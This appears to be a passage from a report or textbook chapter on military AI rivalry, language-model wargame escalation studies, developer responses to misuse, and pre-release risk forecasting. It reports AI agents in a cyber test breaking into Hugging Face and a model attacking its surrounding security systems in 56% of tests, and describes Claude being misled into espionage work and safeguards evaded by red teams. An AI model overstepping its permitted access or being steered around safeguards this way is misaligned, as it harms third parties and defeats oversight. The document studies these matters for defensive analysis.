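Scharre thought "arms race" was the wrong term for what armies were doing. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or computers than a missile, and armies adopt such technologies because they are useful. He still worried that fear of falling behind rivals could lead armies to field systems they had not properly tested, or to automate so much that a battle moves faster than commanders can follow. Both can happen without unusual growth in military spending.

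Governments can end a missile race by agreeing to limit missiles, but they cannot sensibly negotiate a limit on the use of computers. If the problem is untested systems, each government can fix part of it by testing its own, whatever its rival does.

Calling a rivalry an arms race when it isn't one can also do harm. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of running one. The talk alone can make safety rules look like a handicap and foreign researchers look like enemies. It can also persuade the other country to start racing, which makes the original claim true. In Richardson's equations, this amounts to a country reacting to the arms it believes its rival has instead of those the rival actually has.

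Even a change of name could help sustain an arms race. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", keeping the same legal definition. In November, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the Pentagon renamed the office that runs Maven and said that its programmes would continue unchanged. Chinese analysts can read the order and see that only the words are new, but a Chinese general could still cite the name when asking for money.

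The argument against the phrase "arms race" is descriptively sound but incomplete. Jervis's security dilemma requires only two states that alarm each other, and officials in Washington are clearly alarmed. The phrase is accurate for drones in Ukraine, where each army has responded to specific measures by the other. Between the United States and China, it fits some weapons and cyber tools better than office chatbots.

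### The 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026 some leaders of the companies in the AI race called for it to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's view. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had argued in August for accelerating American innovation and slowing rivals, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

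Amodei's steps come in an order that fits Jervis's games. A company can be the first to admit evaluators because it loses little if its competitors refuse to follow. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers, so it wants its competitors to slow down too. Even if American companies slowed down together, they would still face Chinese competitors. Commercially, the leading companies would benefit from a pause that held back everyone behind them, but companies also profit from talk of a race, which attracts contracts and discourages regulation.

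Trump refused, saying that a smart president was all the control AI needed. He has summed up his view as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argues that the United States should not give up its lead. Later in September he persuaded six technology companies to sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, and the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. Neither the accord nor the talks oblige anyone to slow down. Washington therefore rejected the part of Amodei's proposal that only governments can carry out. Companies cannot bind their Chinese competitors, and they could face antitrust trouble at home if they agreed among themselves to limit production.

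### Language models in wargames

Human fear drives the races that Jervis and Richardson described, but armies may soon hand some of the decisions to software. Agent Network, one of the projects in Hegseth's memorandum, is meant to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Several researchers have used wargames to see how language models behave in a crisis.

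In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each run one of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict.

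All five models escalated, even from the calm start, and tended to build up arms against one another. They often justified this as deterrence, which the security dilemma would predict. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to behave helpfully and safely. However, the researchers chose the scores themselves, there were no human players for comparison, and all five models are long out of date.

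*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national-security experts who played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and the results changed with the model and with how the researchers asked the question. When the researchers had the models simulate a team's discussion, the simulated players agreed with each other far too easily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. An army that used such a model to predict an enemy's decisions might therefore get much the same answer whoever the enemy was.

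For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked counter-threats more often than concessions, and no model ever chose to give in, although some reduced the level of violence.

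The 95% figure is a poor estimate of the chance that a real system would recommend a nuclear strike. Twenty-one games is a small sample, the game offered a series of increasingly severe nuclear options, and a model may treat an invented crisis as fiction in which something dramatic ought to happen. The simulated strikes also killed no one, whereas real leaders have had strong reasons to avoid nuclear war since 1945.

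Payne's most useful finding for an army may be that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline. A tester who ran only open-ended games would have judged it cautious, yet real crises usually have deadlines.

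## How developers react to misuse after release

States in an arms race mostly have to guess what their rivals are building. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see more of what misusers are doing, because they have to send it requests. It can examine those requests, close the accounts behind them and change its safeguards, but the misusers can come back and try something else.

### One turn of the cycle

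Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One of them, a platform that offered Claude to life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell it, went through the whole cycle:

1. Monitoring. Classifiers scan requests automatically, since there are far too many for staff to read.
2. Detection. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity, and would take place at a military research institute.
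3. Investigation. Anthropic's staff traced the request to the platform, which served dozens of researchers.
4. Bans. Anthropic closed the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks carrying its traffic, and told governments and other AI companies.
5. A changed safeguard. Anthropic used what it had learned to improve its detection.
6. Adaptation. The operator regained access within days, and later sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

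Anthropic then had to start looking for the operator's accounts again. The bans delayed the operator somewhat, but the chikungunya research continued. Such research can also help develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it detected through automatic safeguards and its own investigators. The number of accounts it missed is unknown, so a higher figure next year could mean more misuse or better detection.

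### Where a block can go

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "misuse chain". Someone obtains the AI and other capabilities needed for the misuse, then carries it out. The misuse harms people, and others respond. The table applies the chain to emails that trick people into revealing their passwords.

| Stage | What a block can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
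| Capabilities | Limit who can use a model, what it will do, or the other things a misuser needs | The developer suspends customers who keep producing such emails |
| Harm | Keep the misuse from reaching people, or soften its effects | The email provider filters out the messages |
| Response | Punish the misuser, compensate victims or change the rules | Police prosecute the sender and the bank refunds the money |

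Blocks at the later stages usually affect fewer innocent people, because there is more evidence by then. When someone asks a model for the best ways to break into a network, it is hard to tell whether they are a criminal or a security tester, but an email provider can see that a message comes from a forged address. A ban acts at an early stage of the chain by limiting access, but the developer can base it on weeks of requests instead of one.

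Nearly every block also hinders some legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the misuse-use tradeoff. They estimate it by multiplying two ratios:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (effect on those misuses ÷ effect on those uses)

The product is the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost. If the block costs nothing to run, the block is worthwhile when the product is above 1.

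Suppose a coding model receives a million legitimate requests a day, each worth $1 to the sender, and 100 harmful ones that each cause $5,000 of damage. The value ratio, total damage divided by total benefit, is 0.5. A filter that stops 80% of the harmful requests and 2% of the legitimate ones has a targetedness ratio of 40. It prevents $400,000 of damage a day and costs users $20,000, so the damage prevented is 20 times the cost, which equals the product of the two ratios.

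If the filter were only as accurate as OpenAI's 2023 classifier for AI-written text, which caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text, the product would fall to about 1.4. If each misuse also caused $500 of damage instead of $5,000, the product would be about 0.14 and the filter would do more harm than good. Developers seldom publish the figures that outsiders would need to make this calculation for a real filter.

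### The GTG-1002 espionage case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

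The operators built a framework that split an attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and reported back for approval. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. Claude later sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Claude is trained to refuse such work, but the group misled it about the purpose, and determined people can get around most safeguards some of the time.

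Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect such attacks earlier. It disclosed the operation publicly on 13 November, about two months after discovering it. It has not said when the operation began, so the public does not know how long it ran undetected.

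Several security researchers were sceptical. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack that other organisations can look for in their own systems. He also said that existing defences could already detect the techniques. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports the reply of Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Anderljung and Hazell argue that developers should keep quiet about how they detect misuse, much as police do not advertise where speed cameras are. That is a good reason to hide how a classifier works, but it applies much less to traces on a victim's network.

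In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that hackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it attributed the attack and that no government had publicly confirmed it. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought it odd for Chinese state hackers to use an American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Meta was giving away its models' weights at the time, so it also had a stake in how the government regulated AI.

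The doubts about how autonomously Claude acted are the most persuasive. Anthropic estimated the 80–90% figure from its own records, and the figure appears to leave out the framework. Klein said people had built it and called it the hardest part. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the operators had to check its work. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had claimed thousands of requests per second when the true rate was often several per second.

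The low success rate is weaker evidence against the report. Breaking into a handful of 30 targets may be a good result for a small team, and Klein thought the work would have taken about ten people without Claude. The claim that Claude saved the group a lot of labour still holds up fairly well, but there is little sign that it gave them new skills.

### State-linked users and surveillance tools

OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and described more than 40 networks. In February 2025 it reported banning accounts, probably in China, that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests in Western countries. The tool seemed to run on Meta's open-weight Llama, so the bans could not shut it down. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini models among state-backed hackers.

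Developers also report misuse by criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion scheme, a North Korean employment fraud and AI-generated ransomware sold by someone with only basic coding skills.

Anthropic's 2026 cases include several attempts to build or run surveillance systems. The descriptions of the users are Anthropic's.

| Users | What they did with Claude | Counts | Result of the ban |
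|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant working for Mali's state intelligence service | Built a platform to intercept calls and texts | About 25 million SIM cards on three networks | Ended his design work, but the platform runs on local models |
| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Built a browser add-on that collected identities, and a front end for surveillance files | 16 accounts; 155,216 tweets analysed; 39 opposition accounts named | Closed all 16 accounts |
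| Users linked to Chinese municipal police and state security | Wrote reports on dissidents and chose people to "control" | Three accounts; 10 private citizens named | Closed the accounts |
| S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor | Classified social-media users by location and politics | More than 255 fake accounts prepared | Stopped it at the pilot stage |

Claude refused the Iranian users' explicit requests for profiles and propaganda but often helped them with software, which makes sense because the code for a surveillance database can look much like the code for a customer database. Claude was also inconsistent in the Chinese cases. It refused one request to process a weekly report on unrest, but later gave the same user the guidance that named the 10 citizens.

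Anthropic also found six groups using Claude for weapons work. A cell in northern Yemen used it to write guidance software, test-fired a rocket, and came back within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. A small team in Russia worked on a swarm of attack drones whose software could choose targets, including people, without human approval. Anthropic treats this work as misuse because its general terms forbid weapons development. Its Pentagon contract reportedly allowed weapons development, so whether the same kind of work counts as misuse can depend on the customer.

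Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such misuse is. Only one of them, in which people illicitly used Claude to train another model, involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models. This may be because those models have stronger safeguards, but fewer people can use Mythos, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices. Outside sources support some of its findings. Its description of S2T closely matches a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, and Microsoft reported in July 2026 on a technique that Anthropic saw a Russian espionage group use to steal data from hotel guests.

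### What delay costs

Reactive defence lets some harm through while the developer catches up. If misuse does harm at a steady rate, the total is:

harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to roll out the fix)

Suppose fraudsters using a model steal $20,000 a day. If the developer takes 30 days to notice, 5 to decide what to do and 10 to roll out a fix, the fraudsters take $900,000. Halving the detection time would save $300,000, while halving both of the other delays would save only $150,000, so in this example detection is the best place to spend money.

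A ban does not always end the misuse, so the time the attacker takes to adapt also matters. If the developer takes a total of D days to stop the misuse and the attacker needs A days to resume it, the attacker is active for D ÷ (D + A) of the time.

| Developer's delay D | Attacker's adaptation time A | Share of time the attacker is active |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 15 days | 75% |
| 5 days | 15 days | 25% |
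| 5 days | 1 day | 83% |

In the last two rows the developer is equally fast, but an attacker who adapts within a day cancels most of the benefit. AI appears to be shortening the time attackers need to adapt. The Russian group set up AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise such a tool, because the attackers had to make a new one by hand.

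Some thefts are also over before a developer can react. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another suspected member took login tokens covering more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. An investigation as long as the one into GTG-1002 would not have recovered that data, though it might have protected later victims.

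### Why reaction works against spam and fraud

According to Anderljung and Hazell, researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see 300 times as many spam emails if companies did not invest in blocking them. Spammers have been adapting to filters for decades, but email is still usable.

Reacting to misuse after it happens works well for spam because a single message does little damage, so providers can let some through while they learn. They see huge numbers of examples, which makes a new trick easy to notice. They also run the mail servers, so an improved filter protects all their customers without anyone installing it. Filtering out a legitimate message by mistake does little harm too, since the user can retrieve it from the spam folder.

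Card fraud does more damage, but a bank can block a card in seconds and refund the customer. American law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. No comparable rule makes an AI developer cover the losses when somebody uses its model to steal.

Much misuse of commercial chatbots is similar enough to spam that developers can handle it the same way. They can ban a romance scammer, learn from the case and update a classifier on their own servers. The losses in the meantime are limited, though serious for the victims.

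### Where reaction fails

Reacting to misuse works only if developers can detect it and stop it, and if the first instance is survivable. Developers of open-weight models can't detect or stop misuse after release, and people who want to misuse the models can remove the safeguards. Users also sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Beyond the Binary* (2025). The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI accepts that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards beforehand.

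Defences later in the misuse chain still work, since email providers can filter messages and police can make arrests whichever model the criminal used. But these defenders must do all the work of stopping misuse, and they may not know that a new capability is available until they see the damage. Open models also make it less effective to ban users from closed ones. The consultant in Mali needed Claude to design his platform but not to run it. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences, with 12 targets in Taiwan, was running a model of his own alongside it.

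On a closed government network, the developer is equally unable to see how its model is used, even if the weights are secret. Anthropic is in this position with Claude Gov. The storage of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud suggests how long misuse can go unnoticed when a company cannot see what its customer is doing. The misuse took roughly three years to detect, and Microsoft then cut off some services in less than two months, so a faster decision would have shortened the total time only slightly.

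The delay formula breaks down when one event does most of the harm. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in their drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, the program listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built it from public data and software. Someone who wanted to use such a list would still have to make the chemical, which controls on ingredients can prevent, and then spread it. If those controls failed, even a fix made the day after an attack would come too late to prevent the deaths.

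Anderljung and Hazell think that restricting capabilities in advance is justified where the possible harm is very large and later safeguards are weak, even if this somewhat hinders legitimate users. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 with filters that restrict a wide range of biology questions, including many from scientists with good reasons to ask. It said it could no longer be sure that its newest models were too weak to help with dangerous research.

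## How dangers are anticipated before release

Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5's biology answers because it suspected a danger it could not yet prove. To act that early, a developer has to work out which harms are plausible, estimate when a model will be able to help with them, and decide beforehand what to do then.

### Threat models, forecasts and thresholds

A threat model describes one route by which an AI system could lead to harm. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide such a route into five steps. Their example is a theft from an arms manufacturer:

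1. Development. A company builds a model that writes convincing emails.
2. Diffusion. Many people get access to the model, including criminals.
3. Use. A criminal has it write spear-phishing emails, which are deceptive messages tailored to particular employees.
4. Initial harm. An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's files.
5. Impact. The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

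A threat model lists the steps of a possible attack, so testers know what to measure. They can check how many employees fall for phishing emails the AI model writes, which is more useful than asking whether the AI model is dangerous in general. But a threat model covers only a route that somebody has thought of.

Forecasters then estimate when models will be good enough for step three. They usually give the same tests to successive models, draw a trend line through the scores and read off the date when the line reaches the worrying level. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber tests in this way. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If a developer expects a dangerous model in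 ten months and needs six months to build the safeguards, a model that arrives seven months early will come three months before the safeguards are ready.

A developer whose forecast is wrong can still catch the danger by testing each model against a threshold, a level of capability defined in advance along with the precautions it requires. Setting the threshold early helps because a company with a finished model has a strong commercial reason to decide that the model is safe enough.

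### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, in December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

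OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. Its results were preliminary, but it treated Astra as Critical. It paused any internal work on the model that was not under stricter security controls and began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. It confirmed the designation on 1 September, so waiting for confirmation would have left the work under weaker controls for another 25 days.

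OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. As a precaution, OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

By 1 September OpenAI thought its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still worked, so the company also monitored accounts and limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, with other defenders getting access later. OpenAI expected the safeguards to block some legitimate security work initially.

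Anticipation explains only part of this. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the two-week pause followed that incident. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It had a threshold for dangerous models but had underestimated the danger of testing them. It then built a new test based on the incident, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a test modelled on one past incident may not reveal other dangers.

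OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards. It said it would let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but it made the final decision itself and did not publish a figure for the remaining risk.

### The uplift model

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could estimate such a figure. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Theirs relies on "uplift", the extra harm that people do with a model compared with what they would do without it. The developer estimates it in five steps:

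1. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success does.
2. The developer tests the model without safeguards and estimates how much it raises the chance of success.
3. A red team, whose members earn money by getting around the safeguards, records how long this takes for each harmful request.
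4. The developer adds this time to the time an attempt takes. If someone would need 100 hours with an unprotected model and 200 more to evade the safeguards, they need 300 hours for the same chance of success.
5. The developer subtracts the risk without any model from the risk with the protected one.

In symbols:

R = a × D × (average of p(t) over the time t that people spend)

uplift = R(protected model) − R(no model)

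R is the expected damage per year, a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from one success, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t.

Suppose 100 people a year try to write malicious software that would do $10 million of damage, and spend an average of three months on it. Each month of work raises each person's chance of success by half a percentage point without an AI model, and by two points with an unprotected one.

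| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected damage a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1.5% | $15 million | None |
| Unprotected model | 6% | $60 million | $45 million |
| Safeguards double the time needed | 3% | $30 million | $15 million |
| Safeguards triple it | 2% | $20 million | $5 million |
| Safeguards quadruple it | 1.5% | $15 million | None |

If the developer's limit is $10 million, it can release the model once the safeguards triple the time. But if 300 people try instead of 100, the uplift is $15 million and the same model exceeds the limit. Nobody knows the number of attempts that precisely. The calculation also holds that number fixed, although an easier method might tempt more people to try. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false and recommend choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would "cry wolf" and burden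 companies unnecessarily.

The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix any serious weakness within a month. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, all the safeguards failed at once, and the risk took three months to pass the limit because beginners need months to do serious harm. A fix that takes a month would come too late for an attack that takes days, and Clymer and colleagues do not solve this problem.

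The calculation also covers only novices with less than $30,000, which leaves out a state-sponsored group like GTG-1002 or an agency using a model on its own network. It assumes that the safeguards stay in place, so it cannot justify publishing a model's weights.

### Mythos Preview and the head start

A developer that doesn't trust its safeguards can restrict who gets the model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026), it gave more than 40 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven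 cyberattacks more likely that year.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is an example of a well-prepared defender using AI to fix security flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's announcement that the April release fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. An earlier Claude model had helped it fix 22 flaws in one release. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with a typical 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

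Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) found that notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing claims to have found more than 10,000, many of them not yet public.

The model was only part of the reason for these discoveries. Epoch AI points out that companies were also spending much more on the search for flaws, and that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both better models and better techniques for steering them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

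Epoch AI is more confident that Mythos Preview was a big advance in writing exploits. If so, the main benefit of restricting it may have been to keep its exploit-writing ability away from attackers, since defenders could have found many of the flaws with older models. That benefit partly depended on what Anthropic's competitors did. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying developers 16 days later. Its cyber skill was very close to that of an early version of Mythos Preview, although Glasswing's members used a considerably stronger version of Mythos Preview.

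### How long a head start lasts

Restrictions on a closed model stop protecting people once anyone can download an equally capable one. The time before that happens, known as the diffusion lag, is therefore the most time defenders have. This lag is short partly because training keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues note that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

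| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI based its May figure on a broad index of tests, and its other two estimates come from its *Open-weight models*. AISI measured a lag of about four months on short cyber tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks. It has more confidence in the short-task result because it has many more of those tasks. These figures are averages or comparisons with particular models, and an unusual model can take longer to match. If open models kept to the old trend, they would need 11 to 14 months to catch up with a model seven months ahead of that trend, though AISI's figures do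 not guarantee that they will.

If a bank has 60 systems and a team needs a week to search one for flaws, check the results and install the fixes, two teams would finish about 34 systems in four months and all 60 in seven. If the bank spent the first three months approving the new model, the teams would finish only eight or nine systems in the first four months. Checking the results can take most of the time. While Anthropic staff were confirming and reporting the first flaw that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

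Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, who can find it by comparing the old and new code. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Reading a fix is easier for a model than finding the flaw, so this method works before open models have caught up. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Dream described an attacker who needed nine hours to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. Defenders' head start is therefore most valuable if they use it to speed up their updates as well as to find flaws.

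Developers of open-weight models can also give defenders a head start, but only before they publish the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Two weeks is long enough to find a serious problem and postpone the release, but too short for most organisations to repair their software.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

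Some precautions still work after a model has spread. Bernardi and colleagues call these "adaptation", meaning changes in the rest of society that reduce the harm from a capability people already have. The three kinds of adaptation act at successive steps of the arms manufacturer example.

| Kind | What it does | At the arms manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use harder or less attractive | Hide employees' names and contact details from outsiders |
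| Defence | Stops the use from succeeding | Train staff, flag suspicious emails and require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
| Remedy | Limits the damage after it succeeds | Keep some false documents on the servers, so that a buyer can't trust the stolen ones |

Copying a weapon often takes practical knowledge that isn't in the files, so a government can also help by giving engineers reasons not to work for the foreign state.

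The uplift calculation can also include these measures, since they lower either the chance of success or the damage. The drawback of the false documents is that the company's own engineers might rely on one.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. Societies often adapt slowly, and took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after these were widely understood. With AI, only months pass between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available. That is long enough for an arms manufacturer to train its staff, but too short for a country to rebuild its electricity grid.

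### The forecasting record

Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate how quickly AI cyber capabilities would improve. AISI shortened its estimated doubling time, and Mythos Preview then exceeded both that revised trend and Epoch AI's. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber capability, the level below Critical, in February 2026 and had a Critical model by September. These cases come from one field in one year, so they don't show that forecasts of other dangers, such as biological weapons, are also too slow.

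Predictions of harm have a more mixed record. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2026, sceptics of such predictions pointed out that GPT-5.5 had been released with much the same test scores as Mythos Preview and no cyber catastrophe had followed. However, some of those scores came from the weaker, early version of Mythos Preview, and the stronger version remained restricted.

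Attackers have begun to use these tools. Researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). One attack doesn't confirm the warnings of large-scale damage, though. Experts who spoke to Axios in July expected that, over the next two to three years, attackers would start automating their work before defenders saw gains from AI, but it is too early to check that forecast.

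A warning can also look mistaken because people acted on it. If Mozilla fixes 271 flaws and nobody uses them in an attack, either the fixes worked or attackers would never have found the flaws. Researchers could learn something by comparing the number of successful attacks over the following year on software whose makers had early access to Mythos Preview and on similar software whose makers did not. They would have to allow for Glasswing's members including some of the most attractive targets in the world.

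There is even less evidence about adaptation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to make society more resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested" and finds little concrete evidence that most measures work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is hard to prepare for incidents nobody can foresee. Defences against known threats are easier to test. An arms manufacturer could send its staff AI-written phishing emails, train half the staff, and send another batch three months later to see whether the trained half did better.

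## When anticipation is better than reaction

The case for preparing for a danger before it appears is strongest when the harm is irreversible, when even a quick response takes months, or when the attacker can pick the worst moment for the defender. But preparing costs money before anyone knows whether the danger will come. Waiting is cheaper at first, and it lets a developer or government build its safeguard against an attack it has already seen.

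### Why waiting can cost more

Anticipation is better than reaction when the harm can't be undone. A bank can refund a stolen payment and a software company can withdraw a faulty update, but nobody can take back a stolen list of informants or a model's published weights, or bring back people killed in an airstrike. Learning from such a mistake can only protect others later. The check that Palantir added to Maven after the strike on the school in Minab may prevent another such strike, but it could not help the pupils there.

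Reacting takes time even when detection is quick, because someone still has to decide on a fix and roll it out. A developer might update a filter on its own servers in a day, but a water company that discovers a weakness in its pump controllers may need years to replace them. Preparation lets the company do some of that work before anyone attacks.

Attackers also choose when to strike. A government that has found a way into a rival's power grid can keep it secret until a war starts, then use it along with any other attacks it has prepared. A response team that copes well with two incidents a week might then face forty in a night, so its peacetime record is weak evidence of how it would do in a war.

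AI developers decide when to release their own models, so they can prepare while nobody outside has the capability. They lose this advantage if a competitor releases an equally capable model first.

### Disasters that nobody can learn from

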